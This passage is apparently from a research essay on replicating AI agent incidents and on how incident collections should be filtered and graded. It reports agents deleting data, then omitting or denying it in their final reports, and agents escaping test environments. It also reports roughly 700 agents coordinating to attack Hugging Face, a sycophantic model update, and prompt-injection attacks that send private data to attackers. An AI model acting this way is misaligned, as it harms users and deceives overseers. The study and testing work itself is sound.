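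But τ has to be estimated separately for each model, and in this case the models differed greatly. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records in its first six runs or in 60 more, so its estimated τ is zero, though a harm rate of up to about 6% is still consistent with 60 harmless runs. GPT-5.6-sol deleted them in none of three runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three, so most of the deletions must have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

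The experiment also doesn't show how Lemkin lost the data, and The Register's article doesn't identify the command that deleted it. Lemkin complained that Replit didn't separate the live database from the development one and couldn't guarantee that running a test wouldn't delete a database. The rebuilt version fits those complaints, but the exact steps leading to the deletion are partly a reconstruction.

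### Five conditions for a fair test

Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid replication:

| Condition | What it requires | In the Replit replication |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour causes the harm when the hazard is present | A deliberately reckless script wipes out the records |
| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour causes the harm in the control | The same script leaves the control's live records alone |
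| Minimal difference | The two copies differ only in the hazard | Only the tests' database changes |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger temptation than the report describes | Programmers normally run tests after a repair |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a first-hand source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | The builder adds no rule, deadline or hint that the sources lack |

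If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm rates is a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt version. The last two determine whether the rebuilt version tests the claim in the report. For example, a builder could make almost any agent delete a database by adding an urgent deadline, but the test would no longer reproduce the Replit incident.

The second condition is the hardest to verify, because nobody can try every possible behaviour. If a script of reckless actions does no harm in the control, that is good evidence that the condition holds, but only for those actions.

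Language models did most of the work of building the replications, and a model from a different company reviewed each one. The oracle was ordinary code that checked the final state of the files, accounts or messages, because the agents' own reports could not be relied on. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 runs, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 49 runs and omitted or denied it in 18.

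### From 253 reports to 108 replications

The researchers searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They included an event only if an agent's use of a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They counted demonstrations on products already on sale but excluded those on research prototypes.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Incidents found | 253 |
| Verified | 244 |
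| Eligible for replication | 199 |
| Incidents rebuilt | 96 |
| Replications of those incidents | 108 |

Verification meant comparing each record with the most detailed source available, such as the company's own investigation. This confirmed 168 records as they stood and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and sources contradicted the other two. One was a widely reported story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. Nearly a third of the records needed correcting, so anyone who builds a test from a news story alone risks getting such details wrong.

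An incident was eligible only if it resulted from an action the agent chose and the researchers could reproduce it without training a model. They excluded cases where the company's own infrastructure failed or the agent's owner intended the harm. Of the 199 eligible incidents, 72 involved real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. Another 89 were attacks researchers had demonstrated on real products, and the rest came from companies' own evaluations and reports on attackers' campaigns.

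The researchers then grouped the incidents into 38 classes by setting and cause, and rebuilt at least one incident from each. This makes the sample varied but not representative, since a class with one incident could count for nearly as much as a class with 27. Each replication cost $3.28 on average, including the runs with all five models.

### What five current models did

Each model ran three times in each condition of a replication:

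| Model | Harm rate with the hazard | Harm rate in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

The percentages are rounded. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in one of 549 control runs. The gap is too large to be chance, and it shows that, where harm occurred, most of the rebuilt hazards caused it, as reported.

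These averages cover very different cases. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, some but not all did in 39, and none did in 51. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. The Replit case was unusual in how much its outcome depended on the model.

Each replication had only three runs per model, so the researchers pooled the five models and applied a statistical test. If seven of 15 runs with the hazard and none of 15 control runs end in harm, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 0.3% of the time. If only three of the 15 hazard runs end in harm, the figure is 11%, which is weak evidence. The researchers rated 32 replications as supported, meaning the difference was statistically clear, and 23 as suggestive, meaning some harm occurred but the evidence fell short. Two more caused harm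 but had no control runs.

Fifteen of the best-known cases were also repeated 30 or more times with GPT-5.6-luna. Four produced harm in every run, six in between 40% and 93% of runs, and five in none, so only four would be sure to pass a rule requiring harm in ten out of ten runs. The three original runs of each case had correctly shown whether harm occurred at all, but not how often. In a case about unapproved edits to a wiki, for example, harm occurred in one of the three original runs and 12 of the 30 repeated runs. The controls produced no harm in any of the 600 repeated runs.

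Newer models may cause harm less often. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Anthropic's safety filter blocked another 30 replications by returning empty replies, so the comparison leaves out cases that the filter flagged as dangerous.

A model might also recognise a famous incident and behave well for that reason. When the researchers showed three models the opening of each replication, the models identified the right incident in only 12 of the 108. Those 12 were about as likely as the others to be supported or suggestive.

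### The 51 that failed at first

In 51 of the replications (47%), none of the five models caused harm. The researchers had other models read the transcripts of these runs to work out whether the tested model or the replication had prevented the harm. They then tried older or weaker models, or changed the replication and ran it again. They could only remove something that wasn't in the report, restore a missing detail or give the agent more turns, and they made every change to the control too.

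This produced the harm in 39 of the 51 cases. Older or weaker models reproduced it in 23 without any change. One of these cases was a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, which Llama-3.1-8B repeated but none of the five current models did. The other 16 took further rounds of changes. Three of them needed only more turns, and eight needed the replication to include a detail of the original product. Some attacks, for example, relied on the product automatically displaying an image from the agent's reply, which sent private data to the attacker without anyone clicking.

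The remaining 12 never reproduced the reported failure. Seven involved deleted data or cloud services, including one version of the Kiro outage at Amazon. Their reports describe the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output that led to it. Three came from evaluations in which an agent had broken out of its test environment, and nothing in the rebuilt task encouraged the agent to do that. The last two, including EchoLeak, were attacks that hid instructions in text the agent read. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the hidden instructions as attacks and refused to follow them.

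Adding the 39 to the 57 that caused harm at first makes 96 successful replications out of 108, or 89%. The researchers also rebuilt 96 incidents, some with more than one replication, but the two counts are equal by coincidence.

The 89% is also the most generous way to count:

| Standard | Replications that meet it | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at least once, with any model and after any permitted changes | 96 | 89% |
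| Harm at least once with the five current models, before those changes | 57 | 53% |
| A statistically clear difference from the control with those five models | 32 | 30% |

All three figures are valid, but they measure different things. The first is about whether the reported harm is possible, which may be enough for someone who only wants a test for future models. The last is about whether there is good evidence that the harm would recur today for the reason given, so it is the one to use when checking a report.

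Sometimes researchers can rebuild only part of an incident. In July 2026, agents in a supposedly isolated OpenAI security evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Outsiders can't copy the weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the attack relied on, so Wang and colleagues tested only how the agents began to cooperate. They gave 70 agents tasks and withheld the decryption key that half of them needed. When a settings file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for help there. When the file listed a read-only archive instead, none of the 70 posted anything, although the board still worked.

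### How far to trust a rebuilt incident

One way to test a replication method is to have someone else repeat it. Wang and colleagues gave a different model, GPT-5.6-sol, the records of 11 incidents and had it build new replications without seeing the originals. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 runs on the new versions and 11 of 33 on the old ones. These overall rates are similar, but the two versions gave the same result, incident repeated or not, for only six of the 11 incidents. Some mismatches were likely by chance, since each incident had only about three runs per version. Even so, six of 11 is little better than a coin toss, so the result for any single incident may depend on who rebuilt it.

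The review process was strict, perhaps too strict. In a test on 26 builds, it rejected all eight faulty ones but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. It still missed some problems. In seven replications, every control differed from the hazard version in more than just the hazard, and five of these were among the 32 that the researchers rated as supported. In two other supported cases, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any agent that sent an email counted as causing harm. The result in those two cases depended more on the server than on the agent's decision.

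A replication that produces no harm is even harder to interpret. To check whether the harm could occur, the researchers ran a cheap model told to follow every instruction it encountered. This check raised a warning for 44 of the 51 replications that failed at first, but for only six of the 55 rated supported or suggestive. If even a model told to follow every instruction does no harm, the rebuilt situation may lack whatever caused the original failure. Such a result does not show that the report was false or that current models are safe.

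The agents also ran in simple software that the researchers had written, and a commercial product might behave differently. To check, the researchers ran ten cases of destructive actions in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with no person approving the agent's commands. Nine of the ten cases caused no harm in either product. In the Replit case, both products stopped to ask for permission.

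The tenth case caused harm in all six runs. It involved files that a user had moved to Apple's iCloud storage, leaving empty placeholders on the computer. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

The same two models caused harm almost as rarely in the researchers' software (three and four of 30 runs) as in the products (three of 30 runs in each), so the nine harmless cases don't show that the software exaggerates the danger. The two models usually handled these cases safely. The check covers only one kind of incident, and three runs of each case per product could easily miss a failure that occurs 20% of the time.

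Even a sound replication may leave several explanations for why a model took the harmful step. To distinguish them, the researchers returned to that step in 208 harmful runs, made small changes to what the model had read, and had the same model choose again five times for each change. In 118 runs, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. The most common explanations were that the task had asked for the harmful step and that the model had never seen the hazard. But in 62 of the 118 runs, two or more changes each had this effect, so there was no single cause. In another 42 runs, the model kept choosing the harmful step even when a warning appeared right before it.

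Better incident reports would remove some of this uncertainty. When a report leaves out the model's version or the earlier conversation, researchers have to fill the gap with a neutral guess, and a different guess could produce a different harm rate.

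## What would these filters keep and lose in a collection of AI incidents?

A bug like Math-70 can enter Defects4J because the faulty version still runs, the fix is isolated, and a test fails without it.

In both AI incidents and bugs, somebody notices a failure and usually proposes a cause, and the best way to check that cause is to remove it and see whether the failure stops. They are most alike when ordinary code around the model caused the harm, as with the trading tool that had no order limit, because developers can test the repair like any other.

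In other incidents, the company has withdrawn the model, so nobody outside can run the faulty version. In others, the company changes the model, its instructions and the staff supervising it at the same time in response, so nobody can tell which change helped. People may also disagree about what the failure was. There is no reference number for deciding whether an encouraging answer has become flattery, as there is for Math-70, whose test compares a number with π.

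### The Replit deletion

The Replit deletion would fail the Defects4J rules at the first step, because outsiders don't have the agent's code from before and after a repair. The rules would exclude it even though Replit's chief executive confirmed that it happened, as Wang and colleagues note.

A looser filter might accept a rebuilt version instead of the original, but the result would depend on which model the editors tried. In the replication by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records, so an editor who tested only that model would reject the incident. An editor who tested Gemini 3.5 Flash would probably admit it. Java bugs don't have this problem because each entry includes the faulty program.

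### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

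OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This gives a faulty version and a good one, as in Defects4J, but they differ by far more than a line of code. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the sycophancy. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

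Restoring the old version undid all these changes at once, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have to train models with different combinations of the changes. Even three changes give eight combinations, and this update had more. BugBuilder tries combinations of code edits in much the same way, but compiling a Java program takes far less computing power than training a language model.

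The incident also had no triggering test. OpenAI's launch checks did not measure sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Researchers could write a test now, just as developers wrote most of the Defects4J triggering tests after the bug report, but they couldn't run it on the faulty model because OpenAI has withdrawn it.

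A Defects4J-style filter would therefore lose a useful warning that several changes can each look good in testing and still do harm in combination.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US agency that investigates transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's logs and video. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

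| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor detected her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object again and planned to steer around her |
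| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the vehicle's path, recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The human operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to act in an emergency.

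The operator told investigators she had been using the vehicle's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It also named contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

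This incident has something close to a triggering test, with the real crash as the failing run and Uber's later simulation as the passing one. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo, which made the vehicle, ran another simulation using its own emergency braking system, which had been off during automated driving. That system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. However, both companies had an interest in good results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

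Uber's remedy also had many parts. The company changed how the software tracked objects and removed the braking delay, but it also put a second person in each vehicle, installed cameras to detect inattentive drivers and cut the top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

Defects4J includes only fixes to source code. Under its rules, an editor could keep at most the tracking fault, and only if Uber published the code. The entry would leave out the distracted operator and the poor supervision, which are central to the NTSB's explanation. This incident has the best-documented cause of the four, yet the collection would either exclude it or describe it misleadingly.

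### The deleted drive

The Tom's Hardware article *Google's agentic AI wipes user's entire hard drive without permission* attributes the deletion to the AI misinterpreting an instruction to clear a cache, a store of temporary files. The user said recovery software couldn't restore any of the images or videos.

The agent apologised for "a critical failure on my part", but agents often misreport what they have done, so the apology is poor evidence of the cause. The user's account doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused the failure.

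This incident has no old version, fix or test, so it would fail every part of the filter. Excluding one such report would matter little, because a single report can't support much of a conclusion. But readers can notice a pattern across many of them. Lost data was the most common harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, accounting for 32 of the 72 incidents that did harm in real use.

### Which incidents would disappear?

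A filter can remove some kinds of incident far more often than others. The catalogue includes many demonstrations of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read. These demonstrations look very different from the harm that agents have done in real use:

| How the incident arose | Incidents | Had an attacker | Were prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers demonstrated an attack on a real product | 89 | 88 | 76 |
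| Somebody suffered harm in real use | 72 | 10 | 2 |

In a demonstration, a researcher has made the failure happen on purpose, so the instructions for repeating it are likely to be good. A collection that favoured demonstrations would consist mostly of attacks, with few incidents in which an agent made a mistake during ordinary work, such as deleting the wrong files.

Requiring current models to repeat the harm would distort the collection in another way. This rule would at first have excluded 51 of the 108 replications, including 11 of the 12 that rebuilt prompt-injection attacks on real products. Current models usually ignored the hidden instructions and caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs. The rule would therefore remove nearly all of these attacks, which another kind of reproducibility filter would overrepresent.

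The second rule would also give different results with each new model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models did. If editors removed those cases, nobody could use them to check whether a later model had started making the same mistakes again.

Suppose all 199 eligible incidents in the catalogue would reproduce at the same rate as the ones the researchers rebuilt. Of the 253 incidents originally collected, about 105 (42%) would pass a rule that required harm at least once with the five current models, and about 59 (23%) would pass one that required a statistically clear difference from the matched control. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the researchers didn't choose the rebuilt incidents at random. By comparison, a rule that excluded incidents supported only by news reports would remove 29 of the 199 (15%).

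### The case for a strict filter

Jahangirova and colleagues consider reproducibility essential to the long-term value of fault benchmarks because it lets researchers evaluate tools consistently and build on one another's results. They are right about benchmarks, since researchers can't score a tool on a failure they can't reproduce. But an incident collection has other uses, so extending the rule to it requires a further argument, the most persuasive being that some reports are false.

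On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026). Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) shows that the claim was disputed the same day. Two days later, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also covered TV4's denial. The loss was real, since the show needed a complete re-edit, but the AI agent apparently had nothing to do with it.

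A reproducibility filter probably wouldn't have caught this mistake. Researchers could fill a server with video files, give an agent access and vaguely instruct it to free some space, and some model might well delete the files. That would show that such a deletion can happen, but not that it happened in Sweden. The evidence against the report came from the broadcaster. False reports are therefore a much better reason to check sources, which is part of a realism filter, than to require reproduction.

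Checking with the company also has limits, because it may prefer to blame something other than its product. Wang and colleagues cite press reports that an AI tool was responsible for the Kiro outage at Amazon, along with the company's statement that it wasn't. In such cases, an editor can record both accounts and who gave them.

### Admitting doubtful cases

Kumar and colleagues take the opposite approach in their Agent Incident Registry, which admits sourced events and labels what remains uncertain. Users can then check whether the doubtful cases affect their conclusions. Of the 380 records in which an agent acted, 124 (33%) involved realised harm. The figure is 32% without the records in which the agent's role is debatable. Because the registry includes those records, Kumar and colleagues could also classify them all in whichever way lowers or raises the figure most, which gives a range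 of 27% to 42%.

Aviation offers a precedent in NASA's voluntary system for reporting safety problems. NASA combines reports of the same event and warns that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. The reports can still be useful. If a pilot reports nearly turning onto the wrong runway because of a confusing sign, the airport can replace the sign without anyone re-enacting the mistake or knowing how many other pilots have made it.

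People who investigate aviation accidents also look for causes at several levels, from an individual's mistake to the way an organisation works. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme with four levels, which fits the Tempe crash well:

| Level | In the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The operator looked at her phone |
| Conditions that encouraged it | People pay less attention when automation usually works |
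| Supervision | Uber seldom checked the video from inside its vehicles |
| Organisation | Uber's self-driving group had no safety department |

A before-and-after software test would cover none of these, even if it reproduced the tracking fault perfectly.

The main weakness of a broad collection is that people may treat the number of entries as a rate. In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Agents may be making more mistakes, but the same figures could result from wider use or more interest among reporters. The warning on NASA's reports applies here too.

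### A broad record with a tested part

The third option is to admit incidents broadly and test a smaller set. Wang and colleagues did this with their catalogue.

Bug suites already select their bugs from a larger public record. Math-70, for example, was issue MATH-369 in its project's public tracker before it was in Defects4J. If Defects4J rejects a bug, the report stays in the tracker, and researchers can use it to study what the suite leaves out. Incident collections often have no such record to draw on. If the editors reject an event because nobody can reproduce it, the remaining evidence may be a few news articles. This is the best reason not to use a reproducibility filter to decide which incidents enter the collection.

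Choosing which incidents to test can still introduce bias. Within each class of similar incidents, Wang and colleagues preferred those with the strongest evidence. They ranked a company's own investigation first, then a company's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account and, last, news reports alone. This ranking gives researchers more detail for replicating incidents, but it favours incidents that companies were willing to explain.

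A tested set may also draw attention away from the rest of the collection, since it is the part that produces scores. Java repair researchers had this problem when nearly all of them tested their tools on Defects4J.

### A graded record

In the four cases, good evidence of a cause doesn't always go with successful reproduction. A single label such as "verified" would hide this, so a record needs a separate grade for each. One possible design has five fields:

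| Field | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the event | Unnamed source | Named witness or company confirmation | Independent investigation with access to records |
| Evidence of the cause | Unknown | Somebody has proposed a cause | Logs or a controlled test support it |
| Fidelity | Nobody has rebuilt the situation | A partial rebuild with the guesses marked | The original system and data |
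| Reproduction | No attempt | Repeated runs without a control | Repeated runs with a matched control |
| Harm | Disputed, or only shown to be possible | The person harmed reported it | Records or a second party confirm it |

Fidelity covers the same ground as the realism criteria for deep-learning faults, which ask whether the code and data in a suite match the source. The reproduction field should also give the model, date, number of runs and result, including failures. The sources discussed so far would lead to these entries:

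| Field | Replit deletion | GPT-4o update | Tempe crash | Deleted drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Moderate: user's account, confirmed by the chief executive | Moderate: the developer's own account | Strong: NTSB investigation | Moderate: user's account in the press |
| Cause | Moderate: a shared database, but the original command is unknown | Moderate: the developer's early assessment | Strong: logs, video and phone records | Weak: unknown |
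| Fidelity | Moderate: a demo app with synthetic data | Weak: no rebuild | Moderate: simulations based on recorded movements | Weak: no rebuild |
| Reproduction | Strong: five models in 2026, three main runs each for most; harm in about half, none in 15 control runs | Weak: none | Moderate: later software avoided the crash in Uber's simulation | Weak: none |
| Harm | Strong: lost records, later restored | Moderate: many user reports, extent unknown | Strong: one death | Moderate: user reported lost images and videos |

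"Strong" under reproduction describes the quality of the test, not its result. The entry for Replit should also include the 60 later runs in which GPT-5.6-luna did no harm. A failed attempt to reproduce a harm is useful if the record gives the number of runs, because no harm in 15 runs is still consistent with a harm rate as high as about 20%, and no harm in 30 runs with one as high as about 11%.

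The reproduction entry for Tempe doesn't quite fit the scale because Uber's simulation tested the remedy, not the original failure. A short note is more informative than the grade.

The cause field needs a date and the name of whoever proposed the cause, because explanations can change. On 29 April 2025, OpenAI said it had meant the GPT-4o update to improve the model's personality, VentureBeat reported. Three days later, it published the explanation involving several combined changes, and it might have learned more since. The European Commission's template for serious incidents allows for such changes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it calls for a likely cause at first and leaves the definitive one for the final report.

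Even careful editors will disagree about some grades. Wang and colleagues had a model relabel the 72 incidents with real-world harm without seeing the original labels. Its labels matched the originals for 66 incidents on whether there was an attacker, but for only 55 on the cause. If a record quotes the evidence behind each grade, readers can judge the grades themselves.

### Which uses need which grade?

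Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no agreement on what incident reports are for. The answer affects which gaps in a record matter:

| Use | What the record needs | What it can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people about a new kind of harm | At least moderate evidence of the event | A known cause or a reproduction |
| Designing a new safety test | A clear description of the task, the agent's access and the harm | Proof of the cause |
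| Deciding what to repair | Strong evidence of the cause | A reproduction, if logs already settle the question |
| Comparing models or safeguards | A faithful replication with a control and many runs | The original model |
| Checking that an old failure has not returned | A replication that at least one model has failed | Harm with current models |
| Estimating how often agents do harm | The total amount of use and a complete count of failures | No grade can replace these |

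The Replit report was good enough for an urgent warning on the day Lemkin posted it, well before anyone had rebuilt the incident. Three runs per model would be too few to compare models, even now. The Tempe record is excellent for deciding how to supervise test drivers, but an outside researcher can't use it to compare driving software.

Even a false report can lead to a sound test. Researchers could use the Swedish television story to design a test of whether agents delete finished work, and the results might be informative. They would only have to label the scenario as invented, because its event field would contain TV4's denial.
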